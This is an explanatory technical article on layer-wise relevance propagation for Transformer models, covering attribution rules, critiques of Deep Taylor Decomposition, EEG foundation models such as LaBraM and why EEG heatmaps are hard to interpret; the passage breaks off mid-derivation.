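# Layer-wise relevance propagation for Transformer models: how it works, what it can verify, and why its EEG heatmaps are hard to read

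## Attribution, Transformers and EEG: the background

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network by working backward through the layers and dividing the output into scores for the parts of the input. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues, 2026) applies LRP to a network that predicts whether a person is closing, or imagining closing, the left or the right fist. The network's input is electroencephalography (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. For many trained versions of the network, most of the relevance in the resulting map of the head was on electrodes near the eyes.

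Whether an EEG heatmap shows what the network used is a separate question from whether a person can read it. The heatmap may reflect the network's calculation exactly and still leave open whether the signal at the electrodes it highlights came from the eyes, the facial muscles or the front of the brain.

### Attribution, relevance and heatmaps

An attribution is a set of scores for how much each part of the input, or each internal unit, contributed to one output of a model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) represents the model as a function f, the input as a list of d numbers x, and the attribution as a second list of d numbers, φ(f, x), which divides the credit for f(x) among the inputs. The output is usually a logit, the raw number that a network computes for a class before the softmax function converts the numbers for all classes into probabilities. Softmax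 raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. For example, logits of 2.0 for "left" and 0.5 for "right" become probabilities of 82% and 18%.

Relevance is the attribution score that LRP assigns. If the input came from only three electrodes, LRP might split the logit of 2.0 for "left" into 1.9, 0.6 and −0.5. Positive relevance supports the explained output and negative relevance opposes it. The scores add up to the logit, apart from what the network's bias terms absorb. A heatmap shows these scores over the input, such as pixels, words or, for EEG, electrodes and time points.

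The relevance scores concern only the chosen logit. A signal that raised the logits for "left" and "right" by the same amount would receive positive relevance for "left", even though it would not change the probabilities or the decision.

Attribution also differs from interpretability, explanation and causal effect. Sarpong and Commey use "interpretability" for how far a human can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure. They use "explanation" more broadly, to cover counterfactuals, examples and rules as well as attribution. A causal effect is how the prediction would change if somebody intervened on a feature, which most attribution methods do not compute. Each attribution method rests on a mathematical choice, which for LRP is the rule for passing relevance from one layer to the one below. These choices affect the resulting explanation. Sarpong and Commey cite a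 comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A heatmap therefore needs to be checked even if it comes from a respected method.

The most natural way to check a heatmap is to see whether it makes sense, but this check is easy to misuse because a plausible heatmap may not be faithful. Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model uses, while plausibility is how well it matches what people expect to matter. If a network tells left from right fists purely by the direction of the person's gaze, a faithful heatmap highlights the electrodes around the eyes. A neuroscientist who saw only that heatmap and an unfaithful one highlighting the hand area of the brain would probably choose the unfaithful one, because they would expect the hand area to matter.

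EEG research does not always distinguish the two. *Interpretable and Robust AI in EEG Systems* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines interpretability for EEG as agreement between a model's inner workings and physiological principles, which makes plausibility part of the definition. *Beyond Accuracy* (Širca, Alimardani and colleagues, 2026) is more careful. It uses attribution maps to test plausibility and calls a pass "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of trustworthy decoding. A pass may not even be necessary, because an expert would at first have rejected the maps from some sleep models that Zhou and colleagues describe. Those models used eye-movement signals at the outer electrodes, which researchers had long overlooked but which turned out to track the state of sleep closely.

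### What a Transformer computes

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, called tokens, together. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word, and in an EEG model it is typically a short stretch of signal from one electrode. Each token enters the network as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The network's central operation ignores the order of the tokens, so the network adds to each vector a positional encoding, a second vector that marks the token's position in the sequence.

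The central operation is attention, which moves information between tokens. The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the sequence, which yields one number per token. It divides these numbers by √d, where d is the length of a key, and the softmax turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The result is the average of all the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values of the whole sequence stacked into matrices Q, K and V, this becomes

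Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

If two tokens have keys of length 4, √d is 2. Suppose the first token's query has a dot product of 4 with its own key and 2 with its neighbour's key. Dividing by √d gives 2 and 1, and the softmax turns these into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the tokens' values are the single numbers 10 and 0, the first token's output is 7.3. The neighbour can affect this output both through its value, which enters the weighted average, and through its key, which changes the weight every value receives. Without the neighbour, the output would be 10. Because the neighbour's value is 0, it lowers the output to 7.3 only by changing the weights.

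An attention layer performs several such calculations in parallel, each with its own matrices, and each calculation is called an attention head. A feed-forward layer then processes each token separately, using two linear layers with a nonlinear function between them. Residual connections add the attention layer's input to its output, and do the same for the feed-forward layer, so a token's vector accumulates changes as it passes through the network. Normalization keeps the numbers in a workable range by subtracting a vector's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. One attention layer and one feed-forward layer, with their normalizations and residual connections, make up a block, and a Transformer is a stack of blocks.

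Attention and normalization are awkward for a method that splits an output into shares. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and normalization divides by a quantity computed from the input. The original LRP rules were developed for image networks without attention.

### What EEG records

EEG measures voltages between points on the scalp many times a second. A recording is a table of numbers with one row per electrode and one column per time point. The international 10–20 system names electrodes by position. Letters mark the region (F for frontal, C for central, P for parietal, O for occipital, T for temporal), odd numbers are on the left, even numbers are on the right, and "z" marks the midline. Cz, for example, is at the top of the head. The voltages are typically within a tenth of a millivolt of zero. EEG can show precisely when brain activity occurs but only roughly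 where, because every electrode picks up a blurred mixture of signals from many sources.

Much of the information in EEG lies in rhythms, which researchers divide into delta (below about 4 cycles per second, or hertz), theta (4 to 8), alpha (8 to 13), beta (13 to 30) and gamma (above 30), though the limits vary a little between textbooks. Alpha activity at the back of the head increases when a person closes their eyes. When a person moves a hand, or imagines moving it, alpha and beta power falls over the sensorimotor area, mainly on the opposite side of the head. A decoder that distinguishes left-fist from right-fist movement should detect this drop. Other tasks rely on evoked responses, which are brief deflections that follow a stimulus, such as the P300, which occurs about 300 milliseconds after an event the person was waiting for.

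The electrodes also record much that does not come from the brain. The front and back of the eyeball differ in voltage, so every blink and glance shifts the potential at the front of the head, often by more than brain activity does. Muscles in the jaw, face and neck add fast activity that overlaps the beta and gamma bands. Heartbeats also appear in the recording, most strongly at the electrodes nearest the heart. An artifact that occurs equally in all conditions is only noise, but a network can use one that accompanies a particular condition to identify that condition. For example, a marker on the left of a screen that tells a person to close the left fist also draws the eyes to the left, and nothing in training makes the network rely on brain activity related to the hand rather than on the signal from the eyes.

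### EEG foundation models and the example of LaBraM

Labelled EEG is scarce and expensive, but unlabelled recordings are plentiful. An EEG foundation model first learns from thousands of hours of unlabelled EEG (pretraining). Researchers then adapt it to a particular task with a smaller labelled set (fine-tuning). Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 such models in *EEG-FM-Compass* and found that about 84% have a Transformer backbone.

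LaBraM, the model behind the left-or-right-fist study, is a typical case. Jiang, Zhao and Lu (2024), in *Large Brain Model for Learning Generic Representations with Tremendous EEG Data*, filter the recording to between 0.1 and 75 hertz, remove power-line hum and resample to 200 values per second. They then cut each electrode's signal into one-second patches of 200 values. The model accepts at most 256 patches at a time, enough for 4 seconds from 64 electrodes or 8 seconds from 32.

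Three convolution layers encode each patch separately. A convolution slides a short set of weights, called a filter, along the signal and computes a weighted sum at each position. In the first layer, the filters span 15 samples (75 milliseconds) and advance 8 samples at a time, so the 200 values shrink to 25 positions. Eight filters at 25 positions produce 200 numbers again, and the other two layers keep that size. The model then adds two learned vectors to the encoded patch, one for the second it covers and one for its electrode. These vectors serve as the positional encoding and let one model handle caps with different sets of electrodes.

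The patches then pass through 12 attention blocks with 10 heads each. Any patch can exchange information with any other from the first block onward, across both electrodes and time. LaBraM changes one detail of the standard attention formula by normalizing queries and keys before taking their dot products, to stop the values from growing too large. After the last block, it averages the outputs of all patches and feeds the average to a small prediction layer.

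Four seconds of 64-electrode EEG contain 51,200 input values, and LRP gives each one a score. Nobody can inspect that many scores for each of thousands of recordings, so Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues aggregate them over recordings and time points to get a map of the head, or over electrodes to get a time course. Published EEG heatmaps are usually summaries of this kind, and the averaging may hide a pattern that appears at different moments in different trials.

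For pretraining, Jiang and colleagues first built a dictionary of 8,192 codes for one-second patches by training a network to recover a patch's frequency content from its code. Training failed to converge when they tried to reconstruct the raw signal instead. They then hid half of the patches in each sample and trained LaBraM to predict the hidden patches' codes from the rest. They used about 2,535 hours of data, nearly three quarters of it from clinical recordings at Temple University Hospital. Another 47 hours came from the public movement dataset that later supplied the left-or-right-fist recordings, though pretraining used none of the labels.

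LaBraM exists in three sizes, with 5.8 million, 46 million and 369 million parameters. According to *MAGE* (2026), which uses LaBraM as a comparison model, only the smallest, LaBraM-Base, has publicly available pretrained weights. Independent studies of LaBraM, including those that use LRP, are therefore in effect studies of the Base version.

### How good these models are

Jiang and colleagues reported that LaBraM outperformed every model they compared it with at sorting hospital recordings into normal and abnormal. The Base version reached a balanced accuracy of 81.4% (accuracy averaged over the two classes, so guessing gives 50%). The largest version, with 64 times as many parameters, reached 82.6%. Benchmarks from 2026 compared such models with specialised networks, which learn a single task from scratch, and their results conflict on which performs better.

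In January, Liu and colleagues compared 12 foundation models with specialised methods on 13 datasets and concluded that the specialised ones remain competitive on many tasks. The results depended heavily on the set-up. On a four-way motor-imagery dataset where guessing gives 25%, LaBraM reached 46.9% after fine-tuning on other people's recordings, against 38.2% for a classical pipeline of spatial filters and a linear classifier. With fewer than 30 labelled trials per class from the target person and no one else's data, the classical pipeline reached 60.6% and LaBraM only 37.1%, even though the main advantage claimed for foundation models is that they need few labels.

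Several comparisons from May found small advantages at best for EEG foundation models. In tests by Širca and colleagues, the best of six foundation models averaged 70.7% over ten datasets, compared with 64.7% for EEGNet, a specialised network with 3,400 parameters. In *NeuroAtlas* (2026), which covers 42 datasets, EEG foundation models did not consistently beat general time-series models that had not been pretrained on EEG. Banville, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2026) tested 14 networks on 36 tasks in *NeuralBench*. The foundation models REVE and LaBraM ranked first and second, but the team concluded that foundation models "only marginally outperform" specialised ones.

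*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (2026) is the most recent evaluation and the most favourable to foundation models. Chen, Peng and colleagues compared 30 foundation models with 25 specialised baselines on 57 tasks in September, and the foundation models did better on most of them. They also trained identical architectures with and without pretraining. Pretraining added 0.4% on average with 2% of the labelled data and 8.2% with all of it, which again suggests that these models benefit from labelled data more than they reduce the need for it.

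Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of models. REVE, which leads in *NeuralBench* and ranks near the top for Chen and colleagues, is not among the 12 models that Liu and colleagues tested. Liu and colleagues also tuned the training settings for each model, whereas Banville and colleagues used one training recipe for nearly all of theirs. Neither the January nor the September benchmark found that larger EEG models reliably perform better, so LaBraM-Base's small size alone does not make it a poor model to explain.

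## How relevance propagation works in convolutional networks

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to show which pixels led an image classifier to its answer. The network first processes the image as usual, and LRP keeps the output of every neuron. The logit of the chosen class becomes the total relevance. LRP divides this total among the neurons in the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then divides each neuron's share the same way, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels.

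A neuron j in such a network multiplies each input x_i by a weight w_ij, adds up the products and a bias b_j, and applies a nonlinear function g to the sum:

z_ij = x_i w_ij,  z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j,  x_j = g(z_j)

If the neuron has relevance R_j, the basic rule, which later papers call LRP-0, passes this share to input i:

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

An input usually feeds several neurons, and its relevance R_i is the sum of the shares it receives from them. Because the rule does not include the function g, g affects the result only through the neuron's output, which influences how much relevance the neuron receives from above.

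Bach and colleagues required the total to stay the same from layer to layer. With R⁽ˡ⁾ for the relevance scores in layer l, the conservation equation is

f(x) = … = Σ_j R_j⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Σ_i R_i⁽ˡ⁾ = … = Σ_d R_d⁽¹⁾

where the last sum runs over the input values.

A convolution layer needs no separate rule, because it consists of ordinary neurons that share their weights and each take a short window of the input. In LaBraM's first layer, for example, neighbouring windows overlap, so each sample lies in one or two windows of every filter. The sample's relevance is the sum of the relevance passed back through those windows. Attention does need extra rules, and *AttnLRP* (2024) adds them for its softmax and matrix products.

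### One neuron, several heatmaps

A neuron with inputs (2, 1), weights (1, −1) and no bias receives contributions of 2 and −1, so its output is 1. If this output is the logit, LRP-0 assigns the inputs relevance of 2 and −1.

A bias receives a share of the neuron's relevance that does not reach any input. With a bias of 1, the output and the relevance rise to 2. The inputs still receive 2 and −1, which sum to 1, and the bias absorbs the other 1. In general, the inputs of neuron j together receive R_j(1 − b_j/z_j). With a negative bias, they can receive more relevance in total than the neuron had.

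The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the inputs were (2, 1.99), z_j would be 0.01, and a neuron with relevance of 1 would pass back 200 and −199. Bach and colleagues therefore added a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as z_j:

R_i←j = z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

This is the ε-rule. With ε = 0.25, the unstable neuron passes back about 7.7 and −7.7 instead, and ε absorbs nearly all its relevance. In the original example, the inputs receive 1.6 and −0.8, which sum to 0.8, and ε absorbs the remaining 0.2.

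The γ-rule increases the positive weights before dividing the relevance among the inputs. It replaces each weight w with w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is w if w is positive and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.25, the weights (1, −1) become (1.25, −1), and the contributions become 2.5 and −1, which sum to 1.5. The inputs receive 2.5/1.5 ≈ 1.67 and −1/1.5 ≈ −0.67.

Both (2, −1) and (1.67, −0.67) sum to 1, so conservation does not determine the heatmap. Bach and colleagues allowed for this when they first defined LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms could satisfy. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) give two extreme examples in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. One method spreads the output evenly over all pixels of every image, and another assigns all of it to the first pixel. Both methods conserve relevance perfectly without explaining the network's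 decision.

### The basic rule and Gradient×Input

Many image networks use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In these networks, LRP-0 produces the same heatmap as Gradient×Input, which multiplies each input value by the gradient of the output with respect to that value. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, credit Shrikumar and colleagues with noticing this in 2016.

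The proof takes only a few steps. Write the relevance of each neuron as its output times some factor, R_j = x_j c_j. A ReLU neuron with a positive output has x_j = z_j, so the two cancel:

R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / z_j) · x_j c_j = x_i · Σ_j w_ij c_j

The factor for input i is c_i = Σ_j w_ij c_j, where the sum runs over the neurons with positive outputs. The same formula computes the gradient layer by layer. Both calculations start with a factor of 1 at the logit, so c_i is the gradient and R_i is the gradient times the input. In the example, the gradient (1, −1) times the input (2, 1) gives (2, −1).

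The ε-rule gives the same heatmap apart from the relevance that ε absorbs, so the two heatmaps become equal as ε approaches zero. Biases do not change this as long as the denominator includes them, as it does in Bach and colleagues' version. In versions of LRP that leave biases out of the denominator, the equivalence holds only for networks without biases.

The equivalence to Gradient×Input is a problem for LRP-0 because gradients in deep networks are noisy. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of its input space, and its gradient changes abruptly from one region to the next. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues attribute noisy explanations to this effect, known as shattered gradients. Two almost identical images can have nearly the same logit but very different Gradient×Input heatmaps.

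### Why different layers get different rules

The γ-rule reduces the noise by weakening the cancellation between positive and negative shares. In the example, the absolute values of the two shares add up to 3 under LRP-0 and 2.33 under the γ-rule, while the total relevance is 1 under both. The difference matters more in a deep network, where each layer can enlarge the opposing shares it receives from the layer above.

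In practice, users apply different rules to different layers. Montavon (2016), in *Tutorial*, applies LRP to VGG-16, an image network with 13 convolutional layers and three dense layers. The tutorial uses the γ-rule with γ = 0.25 in the lower convolutions, the ε-rule in the middle of the network and LRP-0 at the top. The network classifies a street photograph as "castle", and the heatmap shows positive relevance along the castle's outline and negative relevance on a traffic sign.

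A γ of 0.25 is also the default in the *LRP Rule Overview*, part of the documentation for the Julia-XAI software library, but it does not suit every network. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) studied the rules' numerical behavior in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*. In the paper's 2026 supplement, they tested three networks on 1,000 images by removing the most relevant parts first, and faithfulness fell when γ was too low. For one of them, the image Transformer SwinV2-Tiny, they present a γ of 10 as too low and 1,000 as appropriate.

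As γ grows, the γ-rule approaches the z⁺-rule, which ignores negative contributions and would give (1, 0) in the example. But if every layer uses the z⁺-rule, all the shares are positive, and after many layers the heatmap has almost the same pattern whichever output it starts from. Sixt and Landgraf demonstrated this on a network that answered questions about pictures of simple objects with 93% accuracy. They compared 1,000 heatmaps for correct answers with heatmaps for wrong answers to the same questions and saw no difference. Randomising the weights of the upper layers can also reveal this problem. Kohlbrenner and colleagues had found in 2020 that heatmaps change with the class if only the convolutions use the z⁺-rule and the dense layers use LRP-0. Sixt and Landgraf reply that even then the upper layers can only brighten or dim coarse patches of a fixed pattern.

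The input layer needs its own rule because its values differ from those inside the network. The γ-rule assumes that a positive weight makes a supporting contribution, which is true only if the input is positive. Outputs of a ReLU are never negative, but a voltage on the scalp often is. For inputs that can take any value, Montavon and colleagues derived the w²-rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights:

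R_i←j = w_ij² / (Σ_h w_hj²) · R_j

The example neuron has weights of equal size, so each input receives 0.5. The input values do not affect this split, although they still influence R_j. In an EEG network, the w²-rule would distribute the relevance of each window according to the filter's weights alone, so a moment with zero voltage could receive as much relevance as a peak. When Montavon and colleagues explained a network that detected handwritten digits, the w² heatmaps highlighted the right digit but were blurred and did not line up exactly with its strokes. Heatmaps from a rule that used the known limits of pixel brightness, from black to white, aligned better, but voltages have no such natural limits.

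### Deep Taylor Decomposition

The rules so far may look like a collection of practical fixes. Montavon and colleagues wanted to derive them from one principle, and proposed Deep Taylor Decomposition. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by a straight line or plane. If the function is zero at that point, called a root point, the expansion divides the function's value among the inputs:

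f(x) ≈ Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i at x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i)

Here x̃ is the root point, and each term in the sum is the relevance of one input variable. The root point is an input without the evidence, such as a photograph with the building blurred out. A good root point is otherwise as close as possible to the real input.

A single Taylor expansion of a whole deep network works badly because suitable root points are hard to find and the gradient is noisy. Deep Taylor Decomposition expands each neuron separately. It treats the neuron's relevance as a function of the activations in the layer below, finds a root point for that small function, assigns the terms of the expansion to the inputs, and repeats this one layer down. The rules apply to deep networks only if each neuron's relevance is roughly its output times a positive constant.

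The example neuron computes x₁ − x₂, so every point with two equal coordinates is a root. Each rule corresponds to a different choice among these points:

| Rule | Root point | Distance from the input (2, 1) | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 2.24 | (2, −1) |
| γ-rule, γ = 0.25 | (0.33, 0.33) | 1.80 | (1.67, −0.67) |
| z⁺-rule | (1, 1) | 1.00 | (1, 0) |
| w²-rule | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.71 | (0.5, 0.5) |

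LRP-0 uses zero as its reference point, or root point, which is far from the input. Samek and colleagues attribute spurious negative relevance to such distant reference points. The γ-rule moves the root point closer to the input and reduces the share of negative relevance. The w²-rule uses the root point closest to the input.

Sixt and Landgraf object that the theory does not determine which root point is right. In the example, any root (r, r) gives relevance of (2 − r, r − 1), which always sums to 1. Choosing r = 10 would give −8 and 9, reversing the signs of the original explanation. Montavon and colleagues would reject this root because it is far from the input, but preferring nearby roots does not determine the right one either, since their own z⁺-rule does not use the nearest root.

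In a deep network the problem is worse. Sixt and Landgraf proved that if the root points stay constant when the input changes slightly, the procedure reduces to the gradient times the difference between the input and the root. If the root is zero, this is Gradient×Input again, the noisy method that Deep Taylor Decomposition was meant to improve on. If the root points may vary with the input, how they vary enters the calculation for the next layer down, and a suitable choice of root points can produce any heatmap.

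They also checked whether the usual rules satisfy the theory's conditions. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input. Points in the same region have the same gradient, but in a small three-layer network with random weights, only 38.7% of the root points for the γ-rule (with γ = 1) had the same gradient as the input. A result from such a small, untrained network is weak evidence of how often the condition fails in practice, but the proofs do not depend on this experiment.

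The objection means that Deep Taylor Decomposition cannot guarantee that a heatmap is correct. It does not show that heatmaps from the γ-rule are wrong, and LRP itself is older than the theory. Samek and colleagues, several of whom helped develop LRP, accept that no agreed mathematical definition of an explanation exists, so the choice of rule has to rest on tests of faithfulness. Sixt and Landgraf quote advice from *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), an overview by Montavon, Binder and colleagues, to "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". Someone who follows this advice without also testing faithfulness may choose the rule that produces the most plausible heatmap.

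### The first use on EEG

Within a year of LRP's publication, Sturm, Bach and colleagues (2016) applied it to EEG in *Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Single-Trial EEG Classification*. They trained networks to tell which movement a person was imagining. Five people imagined moving the right hand or a foot, and five others imagined moving the left or right hand. The network had no convolutions, only one layer of 500 neurons and an output layer of two. Its neurons used the function tanh, which flattens out for large inputs. LRP-0 and Gradient×Input therefore give different results here, because a neuron on the flat part has a gradient near zero but still passes its relevance on.

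The team compared the network with a standard method that combines spatial filters with a linear classifier. The network was less accurate for eight of the ten people, averaging 74.9% against the standard method's 82.2%. Its advantage was a more detailed explanation. LRP scored every electrode at every time point of a single trial, whereas the spatial filters yield one map for a whole class of trials.

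In the published examples, when the network was confident and correct, relevance was concentrated over the sensorimotor area, on the side that textbooks predict. The average map over all trials of a class closely resembled the map from the spatial filters. Sturm and colleagues took this as evidence that the explanations were sound, but it shows only that they were plausible, because the researchers did not test whether removing the relevant signals changed the output. They had filtered the recordings to between 9 and 13 hertz and given the network only the strength of that rhythm over time. This range contains the best-known signal of imagined movement and excludes most muscle activity and slow eye movements, so the filtering had already made a plausible map more likely.

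By contrast, when the network got a trial wrong or decided with little confidence, relevance appeared at the back and front of the head. Sturm and colleagues suggested that visual activity and eye movements may have influenced these decisions, but they had no separate eye recording to check this.

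## Why attention breaks the standard rules, and the first extensions

The rules for image networks rely on each input having a fixed weight. Every block of a Transformer such as LaBraM contains three operations whose inputs don't have fixed weights: the product of two matrices that both depend on the input, the softmax, and normalization.

### Operations without fixed weights

An attention head multiplies its attention weights by its values. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.73 times a value of 10 gave 7.3. To pass back relevance of 7.3, the ε-rule has to treat one of the two numbers as fixed, and the other receives all 7.3. Both numbers depend on the input, so applying the rule to each of them assigns a total of 14.6. *AttnLRP* proves that the total doubles for any product of two input-dependent matrices. Rescaling the final scores does not undo the error, because relevance that bypasses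 the attention layer through a residual connection does not double.

The softmax fails for a different reason: its output does not come entirely from its inputs. If a token's scores for all N tokens in the sequence are zero, the softmax still gives each token a weight of 1/N. Early versions of LRP for attention either passed each weight's relevance straight back to the matching score, or treated the part that does not come from the scores as a bias and divided it equally among them. Both methods can assign relevance to a score of exactly zero. That score is the dot product of a query and a key, and might be the sum of 3 and −3. If its relevance is 1 and ε is one millionth, the ε-rule passes back 3 million and −3 million. Ordinary neurons avoid this problem because a neuron with an output of zero contributes nothing to the layer above and receives no relevance from it. *AttnLRP* reports that,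 in a test on the language model LLaMA 2, these two methods produced heatmaps that looked like random noise, with relevance values of up to about 10¹⁵, compared with at most 4 under stable rules.

Normalization makes relevance disappear. The vector (3, 1) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so normalization turns it into (1, −1). Doubling the vector to (6, 2) gives (1, −1) again. The sum of the Gradient×Input scores is the rate at which the output changes when all inputs grow in proportion, and here that rate is zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived the loss for LayerNorm, the usual form of normalization in Transformers. With inputs x, outputs y and a small constant δ that prevents division by zero, the relevance that remains is

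Σ_i R(x_i) = (1 − Var[x] / (δ + Var[x])) · Σ_i R(y_i)

In Deep Taylor Decomposition, this is an expansion at the input itself, and a bias term absorbs the rest. *AttnLRP* states that the bias term absorbs 99% when the variance is 1 and δ is 10⁻⁶, but the formula gives 99.9999%. The loss affects the total, but individual inputs can still receive sizeable positive and negative shares that nearly cancel. A Gradient×Input heatmap may therefore rank the words of a sentence sensibly even when its sum is meaningless.

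### Attention weights as an explanation

Attention weights, which the model computes anyway, are a simpler but poor substitute for relevance. They are the same whichever logit is being explained, so they cannot separate evidence for the left fist from evidence for the right. They also do not reflect the values. In the example, the neighbouring token has a weight of 0.27 but a value of 0. Finally, they leave out the feed-forward layers, where language models store factual knowledge, according to research cited in *AttnLRP*.

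In 2019, researchers disputed whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied recurrent text models with an attention layer. They found that the weights often correlated poorly with gradient-based measures of importance, and they could construct very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that an explanation isn't false just because another one exists. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each input, without training a model that would produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter tried to train such models, the alternative weights they obtained did worse than the originals in a further test.

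The reply defended attention weights as one possible explanation, which they can be even if they are incomplete. *AttnLRP* cites the reply to support the view that attention alone is inadequate. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) also lists "attention alone is not explanation" among the recurring gaps in methods for Transformers.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, kept the attention weights but traced them through the whole network. Their method, attention rollout, averages the weights over the heads of each layer l to get a matrix Ā. It mixes this matrix with the identity matrix I, which represents the residual connection, and multiplies the results for all L layers:

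Â⁽ˡ⁾ = 0.5 Ā⁽ˡ⁾ + 0.5 I

Rollout = Â⁽ᴸ⁾ · … · Â⁽²⁾ · Â⁽¹⁾

Suppose a network has two tokens and two layers, and the averaged weights in both layers are (0.6, 0.4) for the first token and (0.2, 0.8) for the second. Averaging these with the identity matrix gives (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). The first row of the two layers' product is (0.66, 0.34), so rollout attributes 34% of the first token's final vector to the second token. A companion method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow between two tokens. Ali and colleagues left it out of most of their comparisons because the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

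Rollout assumes that tokens mix linearly in proportion to their attention weights, as *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) points out. Rollout also assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, so even if an attention layer adds only a tiny vector to a token, rollout counts that vector as half of the result. It also has the main faults of raw attention, since its scores are never negative, do not depend on the chosen logit and ignore the feed-forward layers.

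Some researchers still use rollout for a narrower purpose. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) acknowledges that rollout is not class-specific but keeps it as a close readout of how a Transformer routes information. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "influence" to describe only the rollout calculation, not how the network's internal vectors change. With these restrictions, rollout can describe where information could have travelled, but not which information supported a decision.

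### From attention heads to input tokens

The first applications of LRP to Transformers were in machine translation. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) passed relevance from the logit of the predicted word back to the attention heads that process the source sentence. They wanted to know which heads matter, so they stopped there instead of continuing to the input words. In each layer, a few heads scored far above the others. These heads mostly attended to an adjacent word or to a grammatically related one, such as the subject of a verb.

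Relevance can differ from attention. The heads with high relevance generally concentrated their attention on a single token, but the most relevant head in the first layer spread its attention more widely and pointed to the rarest words in the sentence. The team then trained the network to switch off as many heads as possible. In an English–Russian model, removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points, and the specialised heads were the last to be removed. This result comes from changing the network itself and supports the LRP ranking, although the remaining heads could adapt during the extra training.

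Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, extended the method to the input. A translation model chooses each word from the source sentence and the words it has already written, and they used LRP to measure each one's share of the prediction. They handled the softmax and normalization with a Taylor expansion, and the linear steps with a rule that counts only positive contributions. The source's share fell as the translation grew longer. It also dropped sharply when they replaced the words already written with the start of an unrelated sentence, even if the replacement was a single word. They linked this to hallucination, in which a model writes fluent text unrelated to the source.

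These percentages depend on conservation, which the method does not guarantee. *AttnLRP* points out that the positive-only rule also doubles relevance in a product of two matrices, and that the treatment of the softmax can become unstable. If so, the measured shares depend partly on how many attention products lie between a word and the output. Voita and colleagues also chose the positive-only rule for plausibility, after including negative contributions produced heatmaps that did not look reasonable on visual inspection.

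*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) combined LRP with rollout. The method passes relevance back to the attention weights in every block. It multiplies each weight's relevance by the gradient of the chosen class's logit with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads. It then adds the identity matrix and combines the blocks as rollout does. The gradient makes the result specific to a class, which plain rollout is not.

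However, the final scores are no longer shares of the logit. *AttnLRP* describes them as approximating a mean squared relevance. Sources disagree on whether the LRP step conserves relevance. *AttnLRP* says it does in matrix products, because it rescales the two factors, but Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, say it does not within the attention layer. The method also discards evidence against the chosen class and gives only one score per token. For LaBraM, that would mean at most 256 scores, one for each one-second patch, and they could not show which part of the second mattered. In a second paper in 2021, Chefer and colleagues dropped the LRP step and multiplied the attention weights directly by their gradients, which improved faithfulness in layers that connect two sequences.

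### Holding attention constant

Ali and colleagues examined where a Transformer violates conservation. They treated Gradient×Input as a form of LRP, since the two coincide in simpler networks, and compared the total relevance before and after each component. Normalization loses nearly all the relevance, as shown above. An attention head adds or removes an amount that depends on the covariance between the tokens and their attention scores. This covariance is rarely zero, because the head computes the scores from the same tokens.

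For example, suppose two tokens are the single numbers 2 and 1, each token serves as its own key and value, and the query is 1. The scores are then 2 and 1, the attention weights are 0.731 and 0.269, and the output is 1.731. Gradient×Input assigns 1.855 and 0.072 to the tokens and 0.197 to the query. These add up to 2.124, which exceeds the output by 0.393, twice the covariance of 0.197. In a deep network, such errors give some heads too much weight in the explanation and others too little.

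The solution is to treat the attention weights as fixed numbers while computing the explanation. The head then becomes an ordinary linear layer, and the usual rule applies. With p_ij as the weight that output token j gives to input token i,

R(x_i) = Σ_j (x_i p_ij / Σ_i′ x_i′ p_i′j) · R(y_j)

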